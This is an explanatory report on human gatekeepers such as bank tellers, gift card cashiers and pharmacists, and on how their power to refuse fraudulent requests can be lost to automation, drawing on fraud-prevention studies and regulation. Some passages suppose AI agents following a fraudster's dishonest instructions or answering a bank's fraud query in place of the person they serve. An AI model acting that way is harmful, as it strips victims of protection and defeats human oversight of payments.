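# Human checks that stop fraud and crime, and what happens to them when AI takes over the work

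## What human gatekeepers do and how their checks can be lost

A gatekeeper is a third party who can stop a scheme by withholding cooperation it needs. Bank tellers, pharmacists, notaries, locksmiths and the people who review orders for synthetic DNA are all gatekeepers, though few of them would describe their work that way. They spend most of their day on ordinary service, but occasionally someone asks for something they should not have, and the gatekeeper notices and refuses. This part of a job is its refusal function. Job descriptions seldom mention it, so a firm that hands the job to software can reproduce all of the service and lose the refusals without anyone deciding to give them up.

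Suppose a man of 78 walks into his bank and asks for $15,000 in cash, when he has never taken out more than a few hundred dollars. The teller checks his identity card and confirms who he is. She also considers the amount, the history of the account, and the phone he keeps glancing at. She tells him that such a large sum will take a while to prepare, and while they wait she asks what it is for. He says he has promised not to tell anyone. The teller fetches her manager, and they decline to pay out that day. Passing a doubtful request to someone with more authority or knowledge is called escalation. The manager reports the matter to the bank's fraud team and puts a note on the account, so that a colleague at another branch will see it if he tries again there tomorrow.

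The teller and her manager identified the customer, inspected his request, delayed it, questioned him, refused the request, reported it and kept a record. Software can take over some of these steps and leave out others, and they do not all protect him equally. Identification did not protect him because he was the target of authorised payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks victims into making the payment themselves. Even a perfect identity check would have let the money go. The delay alone might have helped if he had used it to ring his daughter. The question mattered because his answer could change what happened next, and some banks train tellers to ask it well. A withdrawal screen can also ask for the purpose, but if it pays out no matter what the customer types, his answer cannot lead to a refusal.

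### Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers

The term "gatekeeper" in this sense comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not mainly commit or benefit from but might have prevented. The usual example is accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman used "gatekeeper liability" to mean the liability of private parties "who are able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers".

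*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) notes that Kraakman contrasted gatekeepers with whistleblowers. A whistleblower reports misconduct to someone else, who must then act, while a gatekeeper withholds support and so stops any scheme that cannot proceed without it. If a bank replaces a teller who could refuse a payment with software that pays out and files an alert, it has replaced a gatekeeper with something closer to a whistleblower, and even an accurate alert may arrive after the cash is gone.

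Kraakman would hold gatekeepers liable only under four conditions, which Hu (2021) sets out in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*. First, punishing the wrongdoer directly must be impractical or ineffective, for instance because nobody can identify him or he has few assets; Hu adds that he may live abroad. Second, the gatekeeper's private incentives must be inadequate; a bank that bore every loss itself would hardly need a law to make it careful. Third, the gatekeeper must be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and fourth, to prevent it reliably.

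Reliable prevention is hard to achieve. A wrongdoer may turn to someone who is, in Hu's words, "less vigilant or more corruptible". This is one form of displacement, in which wrongdoing moves from a guarded channel to a less guarded one. Gatekeepers can also have a financial reason to approve what they should refuse. A company whose auditor refuses to sign can hire another, and Van Loo argues that this ability to retaliate weakens the traditional professions as gatekeepers. He studies the opposite arrangement, in which regulators order very large firms to police their suppliers and business partners. The firm doing the checking is then usually the customer, and its refusal can ruin the business it checks.

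Other legal scholars doubt how widely the theory applies. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), observes that scholars disagree about which gate the gatekeeper keeps, and that several have used Kraakman's framework to argue against liability for lawyers and for the underwriters of share issues. He also complains that much of the debate overlooks how a rational gatekeeper weighs the profit from approving something against the later damage to its reputation. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, a 2017 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Andrew Tuch argues that such liability makes sense only if adding it to the liability of the wrongdoers and their firms deters more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to show.

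These are objections to holding gatekeepers liable for their failures, and they don't settle how much harm gatekeepers prevent by refusing requests. Someone who thinks it absurd to sue a cashier may still want to know how many frauds cashiers stop. The conditions about detection and prevention are the useful ones for that question, and they apply to machines as well as people. The gatekeeper must be able to tell wrongful requests from rightful ones at an acceptable cost, and its refusal must be enough to stop the wrongdoing.

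### Guardians who only have to be there

Criminologists arrived separately at a similar figure, the capable guardian. In routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson put forward in 1979, a crime needs a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet at a time and place where no capable guardian is present. The guardian need not be a police officer or do very much. Felson (1995), in *Those Who Discourage Crime*, writes that people can discourage crime simply by being present. *On preventive guardianship* (Elffers, 2023) makes the same point in its subtitle, "being there is often enough". Elffers also describes how later writers split the original idea into a guardian who watches over a target, a handler who keeps an eye on a possible offender, and a place manager who looks after a location.

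A gatekeeper can stop wrongdoing only when someone asks them for something, while a guardian can deter it without being asked. A bank teller does both, because she decides on requests and some people with a dishonest purpose stay away from the counter rather than explain it to her face. An automated check may take over her decisions but lose this deterrent effect.

Felson also ranks guardians by how much responsibility they have for preventing crime, adapting an idea of the criminologist Ronald Clarke. Family and friends discourage crime out of personal ties. Some people, such as security guards, are assigned to prevent it. Others have a different task at work, and Felson calls their contribution diffuse. Strangers, who have no tie and no duty, come last. Much of the refusal function in ordinary commerce is diffuse, so it is easily lost when a job is automated, because the project team works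 from the job's assigned tasks.

The evidence on how much crime a guardian's mere presence prevents is thinner than the theory's fame suggests. Hollis-Peel and colleagues (2011) reviewed the research in *Guardianship for crime prevention* and found that evaluations supported the idea but that high-quality field tests were "wholly lacking". Other research suggests that a capable guardian is willing to supervise, able to detect potential offenders, and willing to step in when necessary. Most claims for automated checks focus on the second of these, detection.

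### Friction that wastes time and friction that prevents harm

Friction is the time, effort, questioning and exposure that a person faces in getting something done. Most of it is just a burden. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction* (2025), treats friction as bad by default and would gladly have AI handle paperwork and dreaded phone calls. But he calls some friction "load bearing", because other arrangements depend on it, often without anyone having planned it. Applying for a job used to be tiresome enough that an employer could advertise a post and read the applications that came in. In software, he reports, AI-assisted applications now flood the public portals, and applying through them gets people nowhere. He expects a similar flood of lawsuits if AI makes them cheap to file, and thinks the courts might be unable to cope.

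In the case of the job applications, the effort of applying was enough to filter people out, without any gatekeeper rejecting them. So friction can prevent harm both by deterring people and by giving someone a chance to notice a problem, and an auditor has to look for both.

At the bank, the teller's two-minute question does far more to prevent fraud than the twenty-minute queue, which wastes the time of everyone in it. An app that removes the queue also removes the question, unless someone deliberately rebuilds it. Mowshowitz advises choosing frictions that do as little damage as possible, which here would mean keeping the question and dropping the queue. He also warns that people adjust to the loss of a friction slowly at first and then quickly. If he is right, a first year without trouble is little evidence that a change is safe. He argues from examples, though, and doesn't estimate how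 much harm any particular friction prevented.

### Three ways to lose a check

The simplest way to lose a human check is for software to replace the gatekeeper and make the decision at the same point in the process. There is still a check, so its owner can test it and compare it with what people did before, and it may turn out better. Some losses will be hard to see on a diagram of the process, because the boxes keep the same names, such as "verify customer", "review request" and "approve".

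A check can also disappear because a new channel bypasses the gatekeeper. A bank teller may still have her job and be as good at spotting fraud as before, but she can't question a transfer that a customer makes on a phone. Testing her skill would give a reassuring result without showing that the check has been lost. It is more useful to measure what share of requests still reach her and whether the doubtful ones have moved to the new channel.

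The third way these checks can be lost is for an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, to replace a human helper in the scheme. Large frauds used to need staff, such as a bookkeeper to enter the invoices and an assistant to make the calls, and any of them could refuse, resign or tell someone. The person or organisation that a human or AI agent acts for is called the principal, and a dishonest principal who uses an AI agent may no longer have to persuade anyone. Experiments on delegated cheating have begun to measure how often people and AI systems follow dishonest instructions. Mowshowitz expects trouble from people willing to have AI lie for them at scale. A bank or shop can't detect the loss of this check by inspecting its own controls, because those controls never included the conscience of a fraudster's bookkeeper.

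In all three cases, the check can be lost without anyone noticing, because a refusal that never happens leaves no record. A fraudulent withdrawal is recorded like any other withdrawal. Meanwhile, the figures that managers do watch improve, as queues get shorter, complaints fall, and fewer legitimate requests are refused. Victims may report their losses to the police or to nobody, so the firm that dropped the check may never hear about them.

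The old refusals were often invisible as well. In *Protecting Retail Customers From Gift Card Payment Scams*, a study paid for by AARP, an American organisation for older people, Bailey and DeLiema (2022) sent researchers posing as customers into 23 shops in a large American city. A second researcher stood behind the first in the queue. DeLiema, an expert on elder fraud at the University of Minnesota, says in AARP's podcast episode *Why Gift Cards Are Gold Mines for Scammers, Part 2* that much of what the team learned came from this second person, who could hear the cashier and the manager talking after the supposed customer had left. The shop's sales data would not have recorded those conversations.

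### The role record of a gift card cashier

An audit therefore starts with a record, made before anyone changes the job, of what the person does. It covers what they see, their grounds for refusing, how much discretion they have, who loses out when they refuse, and what goes on file. A shop cashier is a good first case because fraudsters often tell their victims to pay a supposed debt or fine in gift cards, and many shops sell the same cards at staffed tills and at self-checkout.

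| Entry | Cashier | Self-checkout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it sees | The cards, their value and the means of payment; the customer's mood, a phone call in progress, the answer to a question | The cards, their value and the means of payment |
| Grounds for refusing | A store limit, a rule on manager approval, or suspicion if store policy allows it | A programmed limit |
| Discretion | Can ask, wait, fetch a manager or decline | None, unless the machine calls an attendant |
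| Who pays for a refusal | The cashier, in anger and lost time; the queue; the store, if it loses a sale; the honest customer | The store, if it loses a sale; the honest customer |
| What goes on file | The completed sale, rarely the conversation | The completed sale, and blocked attempts if the system logs them |

The first row shows the largest difference. A New York City flyer for retailers lists signs that a customer may be paying a fraudster, including buying several high-value gift cards, visible distress, and talk of helping a relative or paying a bill. Of these signs, a self-checkout machine receives data only on the number and value of the cards. The flyer advises shops not to sell gift cards at self-checkout. In DeLiema's experience, cashiers or managers who stopped her researchers did so because they knew about gift card fraud and grew suspicious. A programmed limit is based on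 the amount, so it can't distinguish a grandmother buying generous gifts from one who is frightened.

On paper, then, the cashier is much the better gatekeeper, but practice falls short for the reason given in the entry on who pays for a refusal. Store managers told DeLiema's team that a useful conversation takes time and tact, while they also have to keep the line moving. They worried about combative customers. One said that staff on $15 an hour are not going to be detectives, and another person said they were not getting fired over this. If the cashier does nothing, the customer bears the loss, which fits Kraakman's condition of inadequate private incentives.

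Training does not always help cashiers stop gift card scams, because much of it covers fraud against the store instead. In a follow-up survey of some 300 cashiers, about two-thirds said they had received some training, but many of the cashiers and managers the team interviewed had learned to spot stolen credit cards. Several American states now require shops to post warnings and train staff to recognise and respond to gift card scams, according to the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson (2025). Businesses have objected that this is excessive oversight.

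Some automated checks use information that no cashier could see. Walmart keeps a database of where each of its gift cards was bought, where it was spent and how fast, and freezes a card that moves across the country too quickly, according to Axios' *Retailers can't keep scammers away from their favorite payment form* (2024). This check doesn't require an employee's courage or hold up the queue, but it happens after the customer has paid and cannot question her. Of the seven parts of the job, it covers inspecting, refusing and recording. It is a useful addition to the cashier's check but a poor reason to remove the cashier.

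### From the record to a decision

Once a check has been described, the next step is to measure how well people perform it now. The natural measure is the stop rate, the share of wrongful requests reaching a check that it prevents from being completed. Bailey and DeLiema came close to measuring one. Their researchers asked for between $400 and $1,000 in cards and rolled dice to choose the till, so that they could not pick a cashier who looked easy or strict. Nearly 80 per cent of the shops had warning signs, and more than 40 per cent required a manager's approval. Yet they conclude that the shops' measures would limit the purchase in about 22 per cent of frauds and halt it in about 9 per cent. The study covered 23 shops, so 9 per cent is two shops, and one more or fewer would change the figure by about four points.

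Journalists' tests give little evidence that cashiers take more care with older customers than with the graduate-student researchers who did the buying. When CBS News sent in an older volunteer who acted confused, clerks ignored the signs in four cases out of five, and the one person who intervened was a security guard assigned to do so. NBC Washington reports a real case in which a woman bought $32,000 in gift cards over four days for a man posing as an FBI agent, and two cashiers asked her why.

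In AARP's *Gift Card Payment Scams* (2022), a quarter of 111 people who had bought gift cards to meet a supposed obligation said that they were warned. Because all of them had bought the cards, the figure leaves out anyone whom a cashier talked out of buying and cannot show how often warnings prevent a purchase. Another AARP publication, *Working Collaboratively With Retailers to Fight Gift Card Fraud*, cites research in which more than half of the fraud targets who reported that a third party stepped in avoided losing money. But *In their own words* (2023), a study of fraud victims and near victims, counted only seven cases in which the bank stopped a transaction and one in which the credit card company did. Both findings can be true if intervention often works but seldom happens.

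A check with a low baseline can still have value. The store may never have given its cashiers the time or backing to refuse, in which case a fair test would compare the new machine with cashiers who have both.

Once the auditor has a baseline, they test the replacement, mainly with authorised seeded tests, which mix requests with a known right answer into ordinary work. Some of these requests must be legitimate, since otherwise a system that refused everybody would score perfectly. Once the replacement is running, the auditor tracks reported losses, complaints from honest customers, and signs that wrongdoing has moved to another channel. The auditor uses these to estimate lost friction, the extra harm completed because a check was removed, weakened or bypassed instead of kept. The decision to keep the person, accept the machine or combine them comes only after this estimate.

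The order matters most for the baseline, which can only be measured while people still do the work. A shop that removed its staffed tills last year can still test its machines, but it has no cashiers left to compare them with.

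## Bank tellers and unusual payments

Bank branches still have enough tellers to measure how much fraud they prevent, and organisations in the United States and Britain have tried. Their figures suggest that trained tellers stop fraud, though the size of the effect is less certain than the headlines imply. But about four in five of the payments that British victims are deceived into making now go through a mobile app, where no teller can ask about them.

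### From noticing to refusing

One June, a woman in her sixties walked into a Fifth Third bank branch in Columbus, Ohio, and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. AARP, whose course the staff had taken that year, reports that she was visibly shaken and turned down the teller's offers of a cashier's cheque or a wire transfer. The manager, India Pitts, took her into a private office and asked about the boat, but she could give no details. After twenty minutes, she began to reveal that a man claiming to be a county sheriff had told her she would be arrested for missing jury duty unless she paid a bond through a cryptocurrency kiosk in a shop.

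Pitts asked the woman why the police would want her to put cash into a kiosk. Pitts then put her in touch with the bank's fraud department and the local police, and asked her to fetch her phone from the car, where the caller had been on hold for 40 minutes. The woman then began to wonder why a police officer would still be waiting. The bank opened new accounts for her because she couldn't remember what she had told the callers. She still wasn't fully convinced that it was a scam until she visited a police station.

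The teller noticed something odd and offered a cheque, which was an easy way to find out more because someone buying a boat would normally accept one. The manager then questioned the customer, slowed her down and brought in people with more authority. The manager never had to decline the withdrawal, because the customer changed her mind. A count of refused payments would therefore not include this case, even though the check worked.

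Questioning a customer takes some skill, because fraudsters often teach their victims to distrust the bank. JPMorgan Chase has hired a behavioural scientist, Elizabeth Huppert, who studies customers' calls with scammers and helps train branch and call-centre staff, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Tellers Play Detective in Face of Rising Fraud* (2026). Huppert says the aim is to lower the customer's trust in the scammer and raise their trust in the bank, enough to create some doubt.

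Tellers can also learn things that never enter a bank's records. *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and came back to their branch because the roofers wanted £15,000 more. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men in the van on suspicion of fraud. Software scoring the second payment would have had the amount and the account history, but no information about the van.

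### The power to hold a payment

If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the bank may want to delay the payment for longer than the customer will agree to. American banks get the power to do this mainly from state law. Federal law requires them to report financial exploitation, but AARP found no federal rule that authorises them to step in while a scam is in progress. By March 2025 roughly half the states had passed "hold" laws, which let a bank delay a suspicious transaction, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Foundation releases report on state hold laws* (2025). These laws usually cover only older adults and others who need extra protection, as the FTC's *Financial Institution Transaction Holds* explains, and a few require a hold instead of just allowing one.

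More states have since passed similar laws. Georgia's took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies when a bank has "reasonable cause to suspect" exploitation of an elderly or disabled adult. Customers there can also name a trusted contact for the bank to call, according to the Georgia Department of Banking and Finance's *Financial Institution Transaction Hold Authority*. Georgia and Idaho allow an initial hold of 15 business days, while North Carolina's new law allows 30 days, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Newly Enacted North Carolina Law Seeks to Encourage Proactive Efforts*.

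Banks don't use these powers often. The ABA Foundation, the charitable arm of the American Bankers Association, surveyed banks in September and October 2024, and 54.5 per cent of respondents in states with hold laws had used them. Many did so less than once a month, according to American Banker's *Banks say hold laws are helping stop elder financial abuse*. Conversations may usually settle the matter, as in Columbus, or staff may hesitate to use the law.

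Britain has one national rule for customers of any age. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the grounds need an objective factual basis. An unusual payment is a reason to make enquiries but doesn't justify suspicion by itself. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and may hold the money only as long as it needs to contact the customer or others, such as the police.

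A hold gives the bank no new right to refuse the payment when it ends. During the regulator's consultation, firms pointed out that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by trying another provider. They wanted to use the delay to talk the customer out of paying, and the final guidance confirms that the rules don't prevent this. The four days are most useful to a bank that has someone available to call the customer.

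### What the BankSafe study found

AARP developed an online course called BankSafe to teach frontline staff how to handle these situations. Trainees play a teller in filmed versions of real cases, pick out the warning signs and decide what to do. In 2018 AARP piloted the course with 1,816 employees of 82 financial institutions, in nearly 500 branches across 11 states. Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology then compared the trained employees with a control group over six months.

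The trained employees stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts and the untrained employees stopped $54,384, according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training*. The trained group saved about 16 times as much in total and about 12 times as much per employee ($865 compared with $70). The per-employee ratio is the better comparison because the groups were different sizes. Dividing each total by its average gives roughly 1,040 trained employees and 775 untrained ones.

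Neither AARP's announcement nor the web summary of Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* mentions assigning employees to the training at random. If managers chose who took the course, they may have picked keener staff, or staff in branches that saw more fraud, who would have saved more money even without training. AARP also had a stake in the result, and Jilenne Gunther, who directs BankSafe, co-wrote the evaluation.

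A single case may account for much of the gap. One customer avoided losing $500,000, according to Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*. If the trained group's total includes that sum, more than half of the total comes from that one case. Without it, trained employees saved about $385 each, five and a half times as much as the others. Trained employees also reported suspected cases at about four times the rate of the others, a measure that one large sum can't distort. Training probably did help, but the twelvefold figure is a poor basis for predicting what another bank would gain.

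The study also can't show what share of exploitation the tellers stopped, because they couldn't report cases they hadn't noticed. The published summaries don't show how many of the tellers' suspicions were wrong.

Gunther told Next Avenue that the suspected exploiter was a relative in 70 per cent of the cases where staff saved money. Much of what BankSafe prevented was therefore unlike the impostor fraud in Columbus. A payee name check does little when a customer knows whom she is paying, and a trusted contact helps only if that person isn't the one taking the money.

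### The Banking Protocol and its "prevented" millions

Under the Banking Protocol, which began in 2016, staff at British banks, building societies, credit unions and the Post Office learn to spot signs that a customer may be the target of fraud, and can make an emergency call that brings police to the branch. In 2025 they made 12,034 such calls, which led to 136 arrests and, by UK Finance's count, prevented losses of £58.8 million. The totals since the scheme began are more than 81,000 calls, 1,662 arrests and £433 million in prevented losses.

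The amount of fraud the scheme prevents each year has been fairly steady. It was £55.5 million in 2022, according to Credit Connect's *£55m of fraud prevented by rapid response scheme* (2023), and £54.7 million in 2023, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*. Arrests per call have fallen. Action Fraud's *£100 million of fraud stopped through bank branch rapid response scheme* gives 664 arrests from the first 16,462 calls, or about one for every 25. In 2025 there was one for every 88. Perhaps staff now call earlier, or more of the fraudsters are far from the branch. Either way, the number of arrests is a poor measure of how many customers the scheme protected.

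The calls and arrests are verifiable, but the money "prevented" is an estimate of what customers would otherwise have lost, and it could be too high or too low. If a customer who tried to withdraw £5,000 would have changed his mind on the way home, or his daughter would have stopped him, the scheme gets credit for a loss that would never have occurred. If he later sends the money some other way, the bank hasn't prevented the loss. But a fraudster who gets £5,000 often comes back for more, as the roofers did, so stopping one payment can save much more than its face value. To improve the estimate, someone would have to ask the customers weeks later what became of the money.

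UK Finance's figures can't be used to calculate the share of attempted fraud that branch staff stop. Victims of authorised fraud lost £35.8 million through branches in 2025, and the Protocol prevented £58.8 million of fraud. However, the losses are bank transfers, while many Protocol cases involve cash, and the scheme now also covers some telephone and online payments.

That extension is meant to keep a human check on payments that customers make outside the branch. In 2020, banks planned to ask a customer making a suspicious online payment to complete it at a branch, where staff could question them. If the customer couldn't come, the police would visit them at home. UK Finance reported that in an early trial, telephone banking staff saved a customer £165,000 by raising the alarm about a payment to a romance fraudster. Surrey Police describe the extended scheme as a response to branch closures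 and the growth of remote fraud. The scheme still depends on a person or system flagging the payment first.

### What has taken the teller's place

In 2020, victims of authorised fraud in Britain made 8,968 payments in branches and 116,157 through mobile apps. By 2025 the branch figure had fallen to 5,289 and the mobile figure had risen to 410,417. Branches now handle about 1 per cent of these payments, so a teller rarely has the chance to question one. They account for about 6 per cent of the money, because victims tend to send larger sums from a counter. Customers have moved the rest of their banking to their phones too, so these figures can't show how much fraud branch closures caused.

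Banks have replaced the teller's checks with several automated ones. One is a risk score, which software calculates from the payment, the account and sometimes how the customer handles the phone. In unauthorised fraud, a thief uses someone else's card or account. UK Finance reports that banks prevented 70p of every £1 of this fraud attempted in 2025. Its report has no such figure for authorised fraud. Banks catch a thief partly by recognising that he isn't the customer, but in an authorised fraud the customer is the one using the app.

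A payee name check, which British banks call Confirmation of Payee, compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. It suits frauds in which a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, such as a solicitor. Those frauds, which include impersonation of the police or a bank, made up over half of authorised losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to dishonest sellers, bogus investments, false romances and advance fees rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million. UK Finance notes that name checks and warnings do less against these frauds, because the customer believes in the person or scheme they are paying. Some of the victims first paid years ago, so not all of the increase is new fraud.

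Apps also show warnings, but the number of authorised fraud cases barely fell nationally, from 232,427 in 2023 to 231,474 in 2024, according to UK Finance's 2026 report. UK Finance had at first reported a 20 per cent fall for 2024 and linked it partly to new warnings in banking apps, according to the trade site TechRound. The trade body revises its figures when members send in corrections or more information. A manager who cited the original fall as a reason to replace staff with warnings would now need other evidence.

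An AI assistant in a bank's app might do more of what a teller does than a fixed warning can. It could ask what a payment is for, notice that the answer makes little sense and ask again. But the bank would still have to decide whether the assistant may hold the payment or call in a person, or only give advice.

### What experiments show about warnings

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports an online experiment that tested different fraud warnings. In a mock banking app, each participant had to deal with an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop for sale on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three requests was fraudulent and contained clues that a careful reader could spot. Of the 15,888 British adults recruited, 8,958 completed all three tasks.

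*Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (Open Banking, 2021), an early account of the same experiment, describes how participants could earn or lose a little money. They earned half the value of each legitimate payment they made, lost the full value of each fraudulent one, and faced a penalty for cancelling a legitimate payment. Every £1,000 in the game was worth £1 of real money, and nobody could finish below zero.

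The researchers randomly assigned people to one of eight versions of the app. Some versions added text stressing how much the customer could lose. Others added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. Half of the versions were "risk-based", asking for more details and showing warnings mainly when a payment looked suspicious. The table uses Open Banking's early results from 8,606 participants, and the main effects in the 2023 paper are the same.

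| Version of the app | Participants who made the fraudulent payment | Legitimate payments completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary app | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary app with loss warnings | 18% | 51% |
| Ordinary app with exit buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Ordinary app with both | 8% | 37% |
| Risk-based app | 23% | 65% |
| Risk-based app with loss warnings | 23% | 67% |
| Risk-based app with exit buttons | 4% | 50% |
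| Risk-based app with both | 6% | 49% |

Buttons that gave people an easy way out reduced fraud much more than telling them about the danger, which made little difference. Targeting the warnings did not reduce fraud by itself, but it let more honest payments through. When the researchers combined targeting with the buttons, the share of participants who fell for the fraud dropped from 22 to 4 per cent.

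The text warnings also stopped having a significant effect by the third task, whereas the buttons worked at least as well as before. But three tasks in one sitting are little evidence of how customers respond after dismissing the same screen every week for two years. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review by the consultancy Axiom Economics, raises the same concern about fatigue and suggests showing fewer warnings, targeted at riskier payments. It also notes that there is relatively little research on whether these measures work outside experiments.

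The participants had advantages that real victims lack. The researchers had told them that some payments might not be legitimate, and nobody was on the phone urging them to hurry. They stood to lose pounds or pennies, not their savings. The warning probably also made them too suspicious of honest requests, so Akesson and colleagues regard their estimates of lost legitimate payments as upper limits.

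Those estimates matter because real fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. If the experiment's percentages carried over exactly, the best version of the app would prevent 18 more frauds than the ordinary one, but about 70,000 legitimate payments would not go through, which no bank would accept. In practice, a bank would show the screen for only a small fraction of payments, and real customers paying real bills wouldn't give up so easily. The experiment is a reasonable guide to which designs work better, but not to what would happen if a bank adopted one.

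Neither this experiment nor the BankSafe study compared a warning with a conversation. The experiment measured the share of people who made a fraudulent payment, while the BankSafe study measured dollars per employee, so their results can't be compared directly. But the buttons that worked in the experiment gave people a chance to stop, wait or talk to someone, which is much of what Pitts gave her customer in Columbus.

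After any of these warnings, the deceived customer still decides whether to pay. A teller can notice that the story about the boat lacks details, ask an unscripted question, and withhold the money while she finds out more. A bank could build some of this into an app by holding the payment until a member of staff has spoken to the customer. That would cost more than a warning, but it would preserve more of the teller's power to refuse.

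### When an AI agent starts the payment

All of these checks depend on a customer being there to read the screen or answer the question. When an AI agent pays bills or shops for a customer, there may be nobody there to do either. The customer might have given the instruction days earlier and be asleep when the payment goes out. The agent then receives any warning, and may process it without any person reconsidering the payment.

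Some of the information behind risk scores also disappears when an AI agent makes the payment. Fraud-detection firms look for changes in how customers use their devices, because a frightened person following a scammer's instructions behaves differently from a relaxed person paying a bill. An agent would fill in the payment form in much the same way for either customer.

The nearest evidence comes from apps that start a payment and then hand the customer over to the bank to approve it. Open Banking ran a second experiment on these, varying where the payee name check and the fraud warning appeared. When both appeared in the bank's own app, 20 per cent of participants made the fraudulent payment. When the name check moved to the app that started the payment and the warning stayed with the bank, the share was 6 percentage points higher. Moving both checks to the first app had no significant effect.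 These were interim results from 1,478 of a planned 3,000 participants, and a person still approved every payment. But they are a reason for caution about splitting checks between two companies, which is likely when one firm runs the AI agent and another holds the account.

The card networks have begun by working out how to identify agents. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It gives a registered agent its own payment token, tied to permissions that the cardholder has given. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs its requests cryptographically so that a merchant can distinguish an approved shopping agent from other automated traffic. Both help to establish which agent is acting and for whom, but not whether somebody has deceived that person. The 78-year-old man at the bank counter had a valid identity card, so checking his identity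 would not have shown that he was being deceived.

It may also be unclear whom the fraudster deceived. A person may have believed a false story and told the agent to pay, or the agent may have accepted a false invoice that the person never saw, or paid for something nobody asked for. The first case is plainly authorised fraud. The other two don't fit easily into either the authorised or the unauthorised category, and the classification can affect who bears the loss.

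If bank records showed which payments AI agents had started, banks could at least measure fraud in those payments. Britain already publishes separate fraud figures for payments that customers start through third-party apps. The average loss per case was £676 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Open Banking (2026), and banks report that this fraud is growing roughly in line with the number of payments.

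Holds also need some rethinking. The British rule gives a bank time to contact the payer, but the Financial Conduct Authority decided against requiring banks to tell a third-party app when they delay a payment the app started. An agent that isn't told about a delay might wait, report a failure or try again. If it also handles its principal's messages, it could answer the bank's question itself. A hold on an agent's payment therefore protects the principal only if the bank can reach that person directly, for example by calling a number that the agent doesn't answer.

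### Customers who were right all along

Some unusual payments are legitimate, such as one for a boat. If the bank holds a legitimate payment, the customer may pay a bill late or lose a purchase, and having to explain private affairs to a stranger at the bank can be humiliating. In the British consultation, some respondents worried about delays to legitimate payments, particularly those that begin in third-party apps. A merchant who sees no money arrive may assume that the customer has cancelled and keep the goods, and the payment may then go through days later.

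A British bank that delays a payment must refund the interest and charges that the customer incurs directly because of the delay, including a third party's late-payment fee, but it owes nothing for an investment that the customer missed. Delaying an honest payment therefore usually costs the bank very little. Because British banks must also reimburse many fraud victims, they have a financial reason to be cautious.

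Older customers are likely to bear more of this burden. Most American hold laws apply specifically to them, and they may already be wary. In the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, participants aged 65 or over were 23 percentage points less likely than those aged 18 to 24 to complete legitimate payments, but only 3 points less likely to make the fraudulent one. An extra warning could discourage some older customers from paying a genuine bill without making them much safer.

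Banks say they need room for judgement. In the consultation, most of those who commented on the regulator's draft list of risk factors wanted it changed or removed. They argued that fraud changes too quickly for a fixed list, and that staff might feel obliged to delay any payment that matched an item on it. The regulator removed the list. American banks also want protection from lawsuits over holds made in good faith. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *DFR Act 23 of 2025 Section 17 Report* recommends giving banks general discretion to hold suspicious transactions and protecting them from liability.

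UK Finance says the industry has put more hurdles in front of fraudsters without creating friction for consumers. Its report doesn't count the legitimate payments that banks delayed or refused, so readers can't check this claim. Some respondents to the consultation wanted firms to report delays for each banking channel, which would have provided some of this data. North Carolina's new law requires banks to keep records for five years, according to PaymentsJournal's *N.C. Banks Can Freeze Some Payments for 30 Days*. If those records include how each case ended, an examiner could work out how many customers had been telling the truth.

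## Pharmacists and doubtful prescriptions

A patient can get a strong painkiller only if a prescriber agrees to write the prescription and a pharmacist agrees to fill it. The two usually work for different organisations. The prescriber can examine the patient and knows the diagnosis. The pharmacist often doesn't know the patient or the diagnosis, but sees prescriptions from many prescribers and can notice patterns that none of them could. The pharmacist is also the only check left when a corrupt doctor sells prescriptions.

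In Utah, AI has begun to take over the prescriber's decision for some lower-risk drugs, while pharmacists still fill the prescriptions. The protection pharmacists provide there depends partly on how much they rely on a prescriber having already judged the prescription.

### Corresponding responsibility

American law holds both the prescriber and the pharmacist responsible for prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids, which it restricts because people misuse them. Under the federal regulation 21 CFR § 1306.04, *Purpose of issue of prescription* (eCFR), such a prescription is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber has the main responsibility, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". An order that a doctor writes outside proper treatment or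 research is not legally a prescription, even if the form and signature are genuine. A pharmacist who knowingly fills one faces the same kind of penalties as the doctor who wrote it.

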